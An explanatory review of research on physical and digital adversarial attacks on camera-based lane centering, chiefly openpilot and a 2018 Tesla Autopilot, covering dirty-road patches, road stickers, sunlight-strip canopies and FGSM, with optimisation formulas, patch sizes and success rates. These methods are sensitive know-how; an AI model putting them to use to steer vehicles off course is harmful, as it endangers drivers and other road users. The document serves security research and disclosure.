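# Adversarial attacks on camera-based lane keeping and uncertainty estimation as a defence

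## How does a car steer itself between lane lines, and what counts as an attack on it?

Automated lane centering is a driver-assistance function that steers a car continuously to keep it in the middle of its lane. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes it as continuous lateral (sideways) control. Tesla, GM, Honda, Toyota and Volvo sell it in some form, usually alongside adaptive cruise control, which controls the speed. Lane keeping is a broader term that also covers simpler functions that nudge the wheel only when the car drifts towards a line. In most current systems, a neural network locates the lane lines in images from a camera behind the windscreen.

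An attacker can make a neural network give a badly wrong output by changing its input in a carefully calculated way, even when the change looks harmless to a person. Such a change can make an image recognition system mislabel a picture or a lane-centering system steer the wrong way. Researchers have caused such steering errors with patterns as unremarkable as a dirty-looking patch on the road. Some proposed defences rely on uncertainty. If the system estimates that its output is unreliable, or recognises that an image differs from its training data, it drives more cautiously or alerts the driver.

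Most of the research used openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software from comma.ai, which also sells the windscreen-mounted device that runs it. The device steers through the car's own controllers. Sato, Shen and colleagues chose openpilot for *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) because it was the only production system with public code, and because its performance was close to that of Tesla Autopilot and GM Super Cruise in published comparisons.

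### From camera frame to steering wheel

Sato and colleagues mainly attacked openpilot 0.7.0, released in December 2019. That version processes a new camera frame every 50 milliseconds. As in most such systems, the software first crops the frame to the road surface ahead, and passes on an image 512 pixels wide and 256 high.

The lane detection network combines this image with 512 numbers that it kept from the previous frame. Lane lines hardly change shape in a twentieth of a second, so this memory makes the output steadier. The network outputs three lines: the left lane line, the right lane line, and a predicted path, which is its direct estimate of where the car should drive. Each line has 192 points, one for every metre ahead. Each point has a sideways position and an uncertainty for that position, and each line has a confidence score between 0 and 1 for how likely the line is to be where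 the network puts it. That makes (192 × 2 + 1) × 3 = 1,155 numbers per frame.

A list of points is awkward to steer by, so the software fits a smooth curve to each line:

y(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³

Here x is the distance ahead and y the distance to the side. The fit gives less weight to points with a larger spread, according to *WIP*, a 2021 workshop paper by Liang, Jiao and colleagues that traces an attack through all of openpilot. Because the curve has only four coefficients to describe 192 points, an error in one stretch of road can tilt it well beyond that stretch.

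From the curves the software computes the desired path, the curve that the car is to follow. On a well-marked road this should be the midline between the two lane lines. Where paint is faint or missing, the midline is worthless and the predicted path is the better guide. openpilot therefore blended the two. In simplified form:

desired path = c × midline + (1 − c) × predicted path

The weight c rises with the confidence scores of the two lane lines. A drop in confidence therefore affects the steering directly, because the car then relies less on the lines and more on the predicted path.

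A controller turns the desired path into a steering angle. openpilot used model predictive control (MPC). At each frame, the controller simulates the car's motion over the next few seconds with a simplified vehicle model and looks for the steering commands that best follow the desired path within the car's physical limits. Other systems use PID control, a simpler method that corrects the steering based on the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Neither controller checks whether the desired path is correct, so if the path leads into the next lane, a good controller will follow it there.

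The last stage limits how fast the steering wheel can turn. In the version under attack, openpilot could change the steering angle by at most 0.25° every 10 milliseconds, or 1.25° per camera frame. Even if an attack corrupts a single frame so badly that the controller outputs 90°, the angle changes by at most 1.25° before the next frame arrives. Sato and colleagues calculate that at 45 mph this moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres in that time.

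An attack therefore has to work on many frames in a row, but if it does, the effect builds up quickly. When the steering keeps turning at its maximum rate, the sideways shift grows roughly with the cube of time. Extrapolating from the 0.3-millimetre figure puts the car about a quarter of a metre off course after 0.7 seconds and about three quarters of a metre after one second. As the car veers, its camera captures a different piece of road from a different angle, so the attack must keep working on images that its earlier success has changed.

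### How openpilot steers in 2026

Little of this chain remains in the current software. According to *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai's account of its March 2026 release, the first change came in 2021, when the company began to ship models that learned to steer from human driving without reference to lane lines. A later release made this the default and removed lane-line positions from the driving logic. According to *openpilot 0.10*, comma.ai next removed the steering MPC from the car but kept it in training, where it supplied the correct answers from which the network learned. Version 0.10 removed it from training too. *comma.ai openpilot*, a third-party technical overview, dates that release to August 2025.

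In version 0.11, a small network called the policy drives the car. Its input covers the last two seconds at five frames per second, and its output is an action. comma.ai trains the policy inside a world model, a much larger network that takes past frames and a steering or acceleration command and generates the next camera frame, along with the actions a driver should take. The world model learned from 2.5 million minutes of driving video. A separate network still outputs lane lines and road edges, but only for the on-screen display. Software for the individual car carries out the policy's output. For this step, *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, an outside study of the code from March 2026, lists a 100 Hz control loop with separate controllers for torque, PID and angle steering.

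Findings from 2019 about how confidence scores affected steering do not carry over to a 2026 car, because the confidence-weighted blend of lane lines has been removed. The basic exposure remains, since a neural network still turns camera images into steering. One step may even be easier for attackers now. In 2019 they could not readily compute how a change in a pixel would alter the result of MPC, but they can do that calculation for a network that outputs the action directly. comma.ai adds noise to the policy's observations and actions during training, but noise is a milder test than a pattern optimised to cause an error.

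There is less evidence on the newer design than on the old one. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested version 0.9.7, which already planned its steering inside the network, and found it highly vulnerable. However, the researchers inserted wrong values directly into the network's output, with sizes taken from earlier attacks. Their simulation shows how such errors affect the car, but not whether a patch on a real road would cause errors of that size in the newer network.

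### Level 2 and the driver's duty

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Chen and colleagues place today's commercial driver-assistance systems at Level 2, where the car can steer and control its speed but a human driver must watch the road constantly and intervene when something goes wrong. In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma.ai states three principles: the driver must always pay attention, the driver must always be able to retake control immediately, and the car must never change trajectory too quickly for the driver to react safely. To support the first principle, the company built a driver-monitoring camera system and a detector for hands on the wheel.

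How well drivers fulfil this duty is an open question for regulators. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in September 2026 after crashes into stopped vehicles that killed three people and injured eleven. The inquiry is preliminary and covers about 30,000 devices, according to the Chinese news report *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (凤凰网, 2026), which cautions that a device being switched on does not prove that openpilot was in control at the time. The crashes involved other vehicles in the lane, not lane lines or attacks, but they cast doubt on the same assumption that the driver will step in.

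### What an attacker changes, and what an attacker knows

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, chosen by an attacker, that makes a neural network give a wrong output. For lane centering, the attacker's task is to find the change δ that solves

maximise ℓ( f(x + δ), f(x) ) over all δ in P

where x is the camera image, f(x) the path that the system computes from it, and ℓ a measure of how far the path bends to the side that the attacker wants. P is the set of changes open to the attacker, and much of the difference between one attack and another lies in it. In classic work on image recognition, P contains every change too faint for a person to notice. For a dirty road patch, P contains only grey, dirt-like patterns within a marked area of the road. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.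 A change to the input of a finished system is an evasion attack in its terminology, and SecurityWeek reports that NIST's own example is a set of confusing lane markings for an autonomous vehicle.

Digital and physical attacks differ in the access they require. In a digital attack, the attacker has already compromised the car's software and alters the camera feed pixel by pixel. A physical attacker needs no access to the software and changes only what is in front of the camera, by altering the road surface, a sign or the back of the vehicle ahead, or by putting a sticker on the lens. The pattern must still work after printing, in changing light, with motion blur and from every angle at which the approaching car views it. However, one object can affect every susceptible car that passes.

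According to CADE's summary, NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the system completely, from black-box attackers, who have only limited access. Sato and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, who buys or rents the same model of car and reverse-engineers it, as other researchers had already done with Tesla Autopilot, or downloads the code if it is open source. The attacker also looks up the car's wheelbase and steering ratio, and drives the target road beforehand to record images. These requirements are demanding but plausible for open-source software. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence, and designs the attack to defeat both it and the lane-keeping system.

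### When an attack counts as a success

A wrong lane line in one image is harmless in itself, so researchers judge an attack by how the car moves. Most use the criterion from Sato and colleagues, which requires the attack to push the car out of its lane before an average driver could prevent it. They measure lateral deviation, the sideways distance at each moment between the car's path under attack and the path it would otherwise have followed.

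The required distance is the free space between the car and the lane line, which is (L − C)/2 for a car of width C in the centre of a lane of width L. The reference car is a Toyota RAV4, 2.13 m wide with its mirrors. It touches the line after drifting 0.735 m in a standard US highway lane of 3.6 m, and after 0.285 m in a local-road lane of 2.7 m. Whether it then hits anything depends on what is there.

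The time limit is 2.5 seconds. California's handbook for commercial drivers gives an average of 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and another 0.75 to 1 second to act on it. British guidance and the US National Safety Council use 3 seconds. Sato and colleagues chose the lowest total to avoid overstating their attack. All these figures describe braking. The argument for applying them to steering is that a driver who is letting the car steer is as passive about steering as an ordinary driver is about braking.

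That argument is reasonable, but 2.5 seconds is still a convention. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* gives human response times ranging from a fraction of a second to tens of seconds for situations that need thought. Sato and colleagues consider their limit conservative and cite a simulator study in which 40% of drivers failed to avoid a crash that came 6.2 seconds after Autopilot had stopped working. However, Chen and colleagues, who also use 2.5 seconds as their default, found that highly alert simulated drivers prevented notably more of the sideways accidents. An attack that meets this criterion is therefore too fast for the average driver, but some drivers would still react in time.

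The steering limits that comma.ai derives from two ISO standards allow a car to move one metre sideways after 0.9 seconds of maximum steering. A car can therefore leave a highway lane without exceeding those limits, long before an average driver responds.

### Uncertainty and unfamiliar images

To warn the driver earlier or steer less sharply, the car needs some sign that its computed path may be wrong. Liang and colleagues suggest estimating two kinds of uncertainty for this purpose. Data (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input. On a wet road at night, for example, glare may hide a worn line so completely that several positions fit the image equally well. Model (epistemic) uncertainty comes from a lack of similar training data, as when a network trained on sunny Californian highways has to find the lane on a snow-covered village street. More training images from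 such streets would reduce model uncertainty, but not the data uncertainty caused by glare.

An out-of-distribution input is an image that differs in kind from the training data, such as an image of a road surface with a printed pattern not found in ordinary traffic. The network may still output lane lines for it with high confidence, and the lines may even be correct.

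## How can a patch on the road steer a car out of its lane?

A dirty road patch is a printed sheet that is laid on the road and looks like an ordinary repair with pale stains. The stains form a pattern that makes openpilot's network detect a lane curving to one side, and the car follows the curve. Sato and colleagues put the pattern on the road surface because openpilot crops each camera frame to the road ahead, which removes roadside billboards and signs before the network processes the image. Repairs and stains are also common on roads, so the patch attracts little attention.

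### Why one fooled frame does almost nothing

If the pattern works in only one camera frame, the steering wheel can turn by at most 1.25° before the next frame arrives, because openpilot limits steering speed to 0.25° every 10 milliseconds.

The geometry of a turning car shows how little this does. With a typical steering ratio of 15 to 1, a turn of 1.25° at the steering wheel moves the front wheels by about 0.08°. A car with 2.7 m between its axles then follows a circle of radius

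R = 2.7 m / tan(0.083°) ≈ 1,860 m

At 45 mph, which is about 20 m/s, its sideways acceleration is v²/R, or about 0.22 m/s². In 50 milliseconds it moves sideways by

½ × 0.22 m/s² × (0.05 s)² ≈ 0.0003 m

Sato and colleagues give this distance, 0.3 millimetres, as the upper limit. It is an overestimate because it assumes the wheel is already at 1.25° when the frame starts.

The same geometry gives a rough minimum time for leaving the lane. If the steering turns at its maximum rate throughout, a car at 65 mph takes about 0.8 seconds to drift the 0.735 m to the line of a highway lane. On a local road at 45 mph, where the distance is only 0.285 m, it takes about 0.7 seconds. The pattern therefore has to work on roughly fifteen frames in a row. If it fails on a few of them, the network detects the real lane again and the controller starts to steer back.

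Those frames also depend on one another, because the camera turns with the car. The attacker has to print the pattern beforehand, so it must still work on the views the camera gets after the pattern has started to steer the car off course.

### Predicting what the camera will see

An optimisation program finds such a pattern by making thousands of small adjustments and checking the effect of each. Sato and colleagues do this with one ordinary recording of a drive along the road, altering its frames to show what the camera would have captured from a different position. Testing thousands of patches with a real car would be impractical, and a driving simulator would be slow and need a detailed 3D model of that road.

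The attacked car's position is calculated with a vehicle motion model, a set of equations that predicts how a car moves. The model represents the car at frame t by a state S_t = [x_t, y_t, β_t, v_t], which holds its two position coordinates, heading and speed. It treats the car as a bicycle, with one wheel at the front and one at the back, and computes the next state from the current state and the steering angle. The difference between the state under attack and the recorded state, Sᵃ_t − Sᵒ_t, measures how far the attacked car has shifted and turned away from the recorded one.

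The next step is to change the picture to match. From the driver's seat this is awkward, because a sideways shift moves the nearby road a long way across the image and the distant road hardly at all. From directly above, the same shift simply slides the picture sideways, and a change of heading rotates it. The program therefore projects each recorded frame into a bird's-eye view, places the patch at its fixed spot on the road, slides and rotates the result, and projects it back to the driver's view. openpilot processes the altered frame, and its steering angle goes into the motion model to produce the next state:

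Xᵃ_t = crop( BEV⁻¹( T(V_t with patch, Sᵃ_t − Sᵒ_t) ) )

τ_t = ALC(Xᵃ_t, Sᵃ_t)

Sᵃ_t₊₁ = MM(Sᵃ_t, τ_t) + ε_t

V_t is the bird's-eye view of the recorded frame, T slides and rotates it, and BEV⁻¹ converts it back to the driver's view. The lane detection network receives the resulting image, Xᵃ_t. ALC is the whole lane-centering system, and τ_t is its steering angle. MM is the motion model, and ε_t is a small random error that keeps the pattern from depending on one exact trajectory.

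This trick works well because openpilot crops each frame to a small region in the middle. Shifting a frame by one metre and rotating it by 10° leaves gaps at the edges, but that region stays complete. The projection treats everything in the picture as flat ground, so it would distort a vehicle close ahead. This matters less on the drives that Sato and colleagues chose, which had at least five to nine seconds of clear road in front of the car.

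### Bending the path

Trying random changes to the pattern would take far too long, so the program needs a gradient, which measures how slightly brightening each point of the patch would change the outcome. The steering angle is the natural outcome to use, but the MPC in openpilot 0.7.0 makes it hard to compute how that angle depends on a pixel.

Sato and colleagues therefore use the desired path, one step before the controller. The controller's task is to follow this path, so bending the path should turn the wheel. They call their formula the lane-bending objective:

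f = Σₜ Σ_d ∇ρ_t(d; {Xᵃ_j | j ≤ t}, θ) + λ ‖Ω_t(Xᵃ_t)‖ₚ

The first sum runs over the camera frames t = 1 to T, and the second over a set of distances D_t ahead of the car. The symbols mean the following:

- ρ_t(d) is the sideways position of the desired path at distance d in frame t.
- ∇ρ_t(d) is the slope of the path at that distance, or how sharply it heads to the side.
- {Xᵃ_j | j ≤ t} is the set of altered images up to and including the current one. The earlier images count because the network carries information over from frame to frame.
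- θ stands for the trained weights of the lane detection network, which a white-box attacker knows.
- Ω_t(Xᵃ_t) is the change that the patch makes to the image, and ‖ ‖ₚ is a norm, which condenses that change into a single number for its size.
- λ sets how heavily this size counts against a pattern. A larger λ produces a fainter one.

Adding up the path's slopes at one-metre steps gives roughly the sideways distance between its near and far ends. Moving the whole path half a metre to the left without turning it would not change this sum, so the attacker gains only from a path that leads away from the lane.

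To steer the car towards the other side, the program reverses the sign of the slopes. The paper puts the minus sign in front of all of f, which, taken literally, would also reward visible changes instead of penalising them. But the paper introduces the penalty to suppress these changes, so the penalty must keep the same sign in both directions.

The network outputs separate points, whereas ρ_t is a smooth curve, so the program also needs a curve-fitting step through which it can compute gradients. Least squares provides one:

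ξ = (VᵀV)⁻¹ VᵀP

P lists the sideways positions of the points on one lane line. Here V is a fixed matrix with one row (1, d, d², ...) for each distance d, and ξ holds the coefficients of the fitted curve. Averaging the coefficients of the left and right lines gives the desired path. The real software also mixed in the network's predicted path according to the confidence scores. Leaving this out affects only the search for a pattern, because Sato and colleagues judge the result by running openpilot's own steering on the altered frames.

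To optimise the pattern, the program simulates a drive, computes the gradient for each frame and combines the gradients, giving more weight to frames in which the patch takes up more of the image. It then adjusts the pattern slightly and simulates the drive again, because the new pattern steers the car along a slightly different course. It stops when the simulated car drifts far enough.

### Keeping the patch inconspicuous

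Without limits, the optimisation could produce a garish pattern or paint a false lane, so Sato and colleagues restrict it. The patch starts as a uniform asphalt grey, and the optimisation may only brighten points, without adding colour, so that the changes resemble dust or white stains. It may change only a set share of the points, which was half in the main experiments. The stains must also stay darker than the lane lines, and the λ penalty pushes them darker still.

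The patch is wider than a lane, so it covers some of the real markings. Sato and colleagues redraw these on the patch exactly as they were, although the attack would be easier without them. The correct lane lines therefore remain visible to both the driver and the camera, but the stains around them are enough to shift the network's output.

### Results on recorded drives

Sato and colleagues tested the attack on comma2k19, a public dataset of 33 hours of driving that comma.ai recorded in a Toyota RAV4 between San Jose and San Francisco. They picked 40 ten-second clips, half from highways and half from local roads. For each clip, they made one patch to steer the car left and another to steer it right, giving 80 scenarios. Every patch was 5.4 m wide and between 24 and 36 m long, and began 7 m in front of the car.

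With λ at 0.01, the setting for the faintest pattern, the car left its lane in time in 78 of the 80 scenarios (97.5%). With λ at 0.001 and 0.0001, it did so in all of them. The car took 0.89 to 0.90 seconds on average to reach the lane line. The minimum is roughly 0.7 to 0.8 seconds, so the patches apparently kept the steering turning at close to its maximum rate for most of the way. *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (2020) describes an early version of the attack that took a simulated car out of a highway lane in 0.9 seconds.

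These results come from altered recordings. The same program produced the frames for designing and testing each patch, so an error in the motion model or the projection could make the attack look more effective than it is. Sato and colleagues checked part of this by adding random errors to the car's position during the test. The success rate was 95% even when these errors put the car an average of one metre away from the trajectory the patch was designed for. They also started the car at 27 different positions, from almost touching the left line to almost touching the right, and the success rate never fell below 88%. They followed up with a scale model, a simulator and a real car, but never drove a real car over a full-size patch.

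The length of the patch strongly affects how often the attack succeeds. The table shows the success rates for patches of four lengths and for two simpler attacks that used the same area of road.

| Length | Dirty road patch | Patch designed for one frame | Drawn white line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% | 3% |
| 18 m | 83% | 9% | 14% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 54% |

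A patch must stay in view long enough for the steering to build up, which takes roughly 15 frames at the maximum steering rate. Starting 7 m before the patch, a car at 65 mph passes the end of a 12 m patch after about 13 frames and the end of a 36 m patch after about 30. The shorter patch therefore has to work in almost every frame.

The patch designed for one frame is made with a common method from earlier attacks on image recognition. Its designer takes a camera frame, shifts and rotates the patch at random, and looks for a pattern that works on average over all these views. Sato and colleagues kept the lane-bending objective for this comparison, so the gap between the two patches measures how much the attacker gains from predicting the car's response. The gap is at least 50 percentage points at every length.

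The drawn-line attack was scored by its best result among all straight white lines joining points spaced 20 cm apart on the near and far edges of the patch area. Even so, a 12 m line almost never worked. On a road with clear markings, adding one line was a much weaker attack on openpilot than a pattern spread over the whole surface.

The pattern does not have to cover that whole surface. Sato and colleagues divided the area into 15 pieces and used only those with the strongest pattern. With eight pieces, a little over half the area, the attack still succeeded in 93.8% of the scenarios, but the average time rose from 0.89 to 1.28 seconds. With six pieces, the success rate was 76.3% and the average time was 1.63 seconds.

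### Other networks and other controllers

A white-box attacker designs the patch for one network, but a software update can replace that network before the attack. Sato and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the lane detection networks from openpilot 0.5.9 and 0.6.6. The 0.5.9 network has fewer than half as many weights as the one in 0.7.0 and a simpler kind of memory. Patches succeeded in 90% to 100% of the scenarios when tried on the network they were designed for, and 63% of the time on average when tried on another version. An update would have stopped some patches, but it would not have been a dependable defence. All three networks came from the same company, so the 63% figure gives little indication of how a patch made for openpilot would affect a Tesla.

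In *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, Sato and Chen (2021) connected four published lane detection networks, each built on a different principle, to openpilot's controller and attacked them on 20 highway drives. Depending on the network, the white-box patches pushed the car out of its lane to the intended side in 48% to 78% of cases, and to either side in 78% to 98%. Patches designed for one network and tried on another pushed the car out to either side in 48% to 95% of cases.

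Those transfer rates are only loosely comparable with the lower 63% between openpilot versions, because all four networks were trained on the same set of images and a departure to the wrong side counted as a success. The networks were also less steady even without a patch, taking the car more than 0.735 m away from the human driver's course in 5% to 30% of the drives. This may be partly because they were trained on brighter, higher-contrast images than those in comma2k19.

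Sato and Chen's experiment also shows why lane-detection accuracy is a poor guide to safety. LaneATT, the most accurate network on ordinary images, was among the easiest to steer off course. PolyLaneNet had the lowest accuracy but was the hardest to steer off course. It tends to output straight lines, which are often slightly wrong but seldom lead a car out of a straight lane. Sato and Chen warn that this bias probably helped it, since highways are mostly straight.

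In a black-box version of the patch attack, the attacker has to estimate the gradient from many trial runs of the network. Success on the intended side fell to between 25% and 53%, so knowledge of the network helps considerably but is not required.

The lane-bending objective also assumes that the car will follow the bent path, as it did in openpilot 0.7.0. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) placed patches in CARLA, a driving simulator, and tested complete driving programs from a public competition. In two of these, TCP and NEAT, the patches bent the path that the network predicted, but the car stayed in its lane. Both programs compare the predicted path with the next GPS point on a planned route, and steer towards that point if the two differ too much. When the researchers switched off this rule in TCP, the same patches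 made the car leave its lane. In NEAT the attack still failed, probably because of how its controller turned the path into steering.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a similar result, in which attacks that made a system miss objects more than 70% of the time had no effect on the car once the rest of the software was running. These findings show that fooling a network may not affect the car, but they offer limited reassurance about lane centering. A GPS rule of this kind needs a planned route, which a driver-assistance system that only keeps to the lane usually lacks. The attackers in Wong and colleagues' experiment also knew only the network and did not design their patches to get past the rules.

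### How small is the change?

Researchers often describe adversarial perturbations as small, and a dirty road patch changes the brightness of the road only slightly on average. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the average change was 0.018 for the faintest patterns, 0.033 for the middle setting and 0.071 for the strongest. The largest change at any point was about 0.2 at all three settings. Attacks on image recognition commonly change each pixel by no more than about 0.03. The stains on the road are clearly visible by comparison, but they don't raise suspicion because they look like dirt.

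A patch of 5.4 by 36 m covers 194 square metres, about the area of a singles tennis court. It is one and a half times as wide as a highway lane and twice as wide as a narrow local one. A patch that has to control the steering for most of a second at highway speed cannot be both small and faint, as a sticker on a stop sign can. Restricting the patch's brightness also increases the length it needs, because a fainter pattern has less effect on each frame.

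A fainter pattern also leaves an attacker less margin for errors in printing and light. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) tested printed posters that make a car's camera system detect objects that are not there. Posters that resembled the road surface depended on accurate colour, so the light, the printer and reflections all affected them. Posters with vivid patterns were more robust but far more conspicuous. However, these posters targeted a different kind of network, and the dirty road patch did keep its effect under varied indoor lighting in the scale model.

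### Would a driver take over?

The car reaches the lane line about 0.9 seconds after it starts to veer, while an average driver needs 2.5 seconds to react. To keep the car in its lane, a typical driver would have to take over before it starts to veer, based on how the road looks. Sato and colleagues tested whether people would do this in an online study of 100 people with driving experience, 79% of whom had used at least one lane-centering system.

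The participants imagined that such a system was steering their car along a local road. They looked at still images of the view ahead 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 seconds before the car would leave its lane, and for each image decided whether they would take over. The last image shows the patch 7 m away, just before it starts to affect the steering. For comparison, participants also judged a grey patch without stains. The researchers described the study as a survey about road surfaces and did not mention attacks.

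With the two fainter patterns, fewer than 15% of participants would have taken over 2.5 seconds before the departure, about the same as with the clean patch. With the strongest pattern, fewer than 20% would have taken over at that point, and fewer than 25% at one second, when an average driver would be too late. Most participants evidently did not think the system might fail to handle a dirty patch. Sato and colleagues chose the middle setting for their other experiments because it worked in every scenario and alarmed people no more than a clean patch did.

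The study has clear weaknesses. Participants responded to still images on a screen rather than sitting in a moving car, and they faced no consequences for choosing wrongly. The researchers also excluded anyone who would have taken over on the road without a patch. They wanted to remove careless answers and people who distrust such systems, but this also removed the most cautious drivers. In a 2021 workshop paper, Sato and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusion may have biased the sample, and that a patch in several pieces, which they did not show to participants, might attract more attention.

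The same paper argues that even if a strange-looking patch put drivers on their guard, it would make little difference to their reaction time. A driver needs 0.75 seconds to move, however alert they are. The car reaches the lane line about one second after the patch first affects it, which leaves about 0.25 seconds to notice the problem. This argument holds for drivers who wait until the car veers. It does not cover a driver who already has both hands on the wheel and is resisting small movements, because that driver may never let the drift build up.

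Manuals could also warn drivers about such patches. Sato and colleagues checked the manuals of lane-centering systems from 11 companies, including Tesla, Honda and Toyota, and found that none listed dirty roads or road patches among the conditions the system cannot handle. They recommended adding both as a short-term measure. By July 2021 they had informed 13 companies of the attack, and according to UC Irvine's *Computer Science Team Presents Research* (2021), ten had replied and begun investigations.

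## What other attacks on lane keeping have been shown, and which worked on real cars?

Other attacks have steered real vehicles off course, although Sato and colleagues never drove a real car over a full-size dirty road patch. Stickers on the road led a Tesla Model S into the oncoming lane, and strips of sunlight led a Honda Civic running openpilot into cardboard barriers. A manipulated training set made an unmanned test vehicle cross its lane and hit a bush. Researchers have also attacked newer driving networks, but only in simulators, on recorded images and with a model car indoors.

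### Stickers on the road

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes two opposite attacks on a Model S running software version 2018.6.1. The team first tried to hide a real lane line. Strong digital noise around the line made it vanish from the network's output, but weaker noise had almost no effect. On a real road, the team could hide the line only with patches that any driver would notice. They suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines.

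A network that can recognise a lane line from fragments of paint may also detect a line where there is none. When the team added three tiny squares to a camera image, the network detected a lane with high confidence. The team then put small stickers on the ground at an intersection, where the painted lines stop. The car, which was steering itself, detected the stickers as a continuation of its right-hand line and drove into the oncoming lane.

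Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern", arguing that drivers can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be prepared to do so. Tencent Keen Security Lab published the reply with its findings.

Jing, Tang and colleagues, in *Too Good to Be Safe* (2021), automated the search for such stickers. The group included members of Keen Lab and used the same model of car and the same software version. By reverse-engineering the software, it learned to replace the camera image and to read the network's lane image, in which a brighter pixel means more confidence that a line runs there. It had no access to the network's gradients, so it tried out many markings and gave each a score:

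S = (total brightness of the fake line in the lane image) / (total brightness added to the camera image)

A marking scores highly if it is faint but produces a strong line. The best of five search methods was particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of trial solutions towards the best ones found so far. It tended to find long, thin markings, which averaged 2 cm by 93 cm across five test scenes. In the camera image, they were only 7 to 28 levels brighter than the ground on a scale of 0 to 255.

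The researchers produced a fake lane on a real road surface with a single white sticker 1 cm wide and 1.5 m long, at distances from 15 m down to 3 m. They then placed stickers at a crossroads and let the car steer itself across at just over 40 km/h. It swerved 5.1 m to the left and continued in the oncoming lane. The paper gives no success rate for this demonstration.

Jing and colleagues report that the swerve took 0.918 seconds, too short for a driver to react, but it must have taken longer. Their figure is exactly the time a car at 40 km/h needs to move 5.1 m sideways if it is already travelling at 30° to the road. A car that starts out straight ahead would need a sideways acceleration of at least 12 m/s² to move that far in the same time, which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver. The driver therefore had more time to react than the paper suggests.

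Placing the sticker at a crossroads also helped the attackers, because the car had no painted line to follow instead. In Sato and colleagues' tests on clearly marked roads, a short drawn line almost never steered openpilot out of its lane. The two systems differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small sticker can do the most harm where the lane markings have gaps.

Tesla confirmed to Jing and colleagues that the attack could change the car's behaviour and again stressed the driver's duty to pay attention. It did not mention a plan to fix the problem. Both teams tested software from 2018, so their results don't show how a current Tesla would respond to the same stickers.

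### Sunlight through a canopy

Attackers can also imitate lane markings with light. Jing and colleagues mention an earlier attack in which Nassi and colleagues (2020) projected images to deceive a Tesla's cameras, but it worked only in the dark and was easy to notice. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2026) introduces a daytime method, the Negative Shadow attack. The attacker sets up a canopy on private land beside the road. It shades the road except where sunlight falls through two long slots, making two bright strips about as wide as lane markings.

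The paper attributes the effect to software that corrects shadows before lane detection and tends to leave bright areas within those shadows untouched. To test this, the researchers reduced the contrast of only the strip in attacks that had worked. The false line disappeared in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the network. The same adjustment elsewhere on the road removed it in only 2% to 18%. Contrast is clearly what matters, but the result also fits the simpler explanation that a bright strip as wide as a painted line looks like one.

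To find effective shapes, the researchers used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on breeding. Four numbers describe each strip: its width, length, distance from the real line and angle to it. The program starts with random strips, brightens the corresponding area of a road image and runs three published lane detection networks on the result. Each strip then receives a score:

f = ½ × (average share of the strip that the networks label as lane marking) + ½ × (share of networks that detect a line there)

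The program keeps the better half, combines and slightly alters their numbers to make new strips, and repeats the process. Strips roughly 6 to 36 cm wide, more than 10 m long and within 15° of the real line's direction fooled all three networks. The attacker has to choose the shape carefully, because only 211 to 403 of the 2,000 strips in one test fooled any given network.

In the CARLA simulator, openpilot 0.9.5 detected a single strip as a lane line but soon went back to following the real lane or the kerb. Only two parallel strips, which together looked like a complete lane, led it away. With 35 m strips, the attack succeeded in 93% of combinations of scenario and speed. Shorter strips worked less often, especially at higher speeds.

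For the road test, the researchers fitted a 2022 Honda Civic with a Comma 3X, comma.ai's windscreen-mounted device, running the same version of openpilot. They marked out a lane on private ground and hung the canopy from a building. openpilot first detected the painted lines, then detected a strip of light in place of one of them, and finally placed its lane between the two strips of light. The car steered into cardboard barriers. The set-up cost less than $250.

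The test used a real car steering itself in sunlight, but the road was far from realistic. The painted lines were 20 m long and only 1.6 m apart, too close together for a Civic, which is about 1.8 m wide. The strips of light were 18.5 m long, shorter than any in the simulations. The paper gives neither the car's speed nor the number of runs. The drive shows that sunlight can redirect openpilot, but not how often it would do so on a public road.

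The attack also depends on strong direct sunlight. In five years of solar data from five US cities, sunlight was strong enough and the shadow at least 25 m long for typically 2% to 4% of daylight hours with a canopy 5 m above the ground, and 9% to 17% with a canopy at 10 m.

Sixty people watched simulated drives and pressed the space bar whenever something seemed abnormal. According to the paper's summary, 83.6% failed to notice the strips. In the detailed results, the figure is 85% on a wet road and 80% on a clear day. In a clear-day video without strips, 86% pressed nothing, so the strips raised the share who reacted by only about six percentage points.

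That is good evidence that the strips look ordinary, and the slow pace of the videos, about 10 km/h or less, gave viewers plenty of time to spot them. However, the simulated car drove normally throughout, so the study did not test whether people would grab the wheel and prevent an accident once the car began to follow the strips.

### Small changes to every pixel

An attacker who can alter the camera image inside the car's software may have simpler ways to steer the car. Tencent Keen Security Lab steered its Model S with a gamepad after breaking into the Autopilot computer. Digital image attacks are still useful to researchers because they show how sensitive a network is to slight changes in every pixel.

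The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. Let J(x) be the quantity that the attacker wants to increase, such as the steering angle to the left, for a camera image x. The altered image is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x))

The gradient ∇J(x) has one entry for each pixel value, and FGSM uses only the signs of these entries. It raises a value by ε if that increases J and lowers it by ε otherwise, so no value changes by more than ε.

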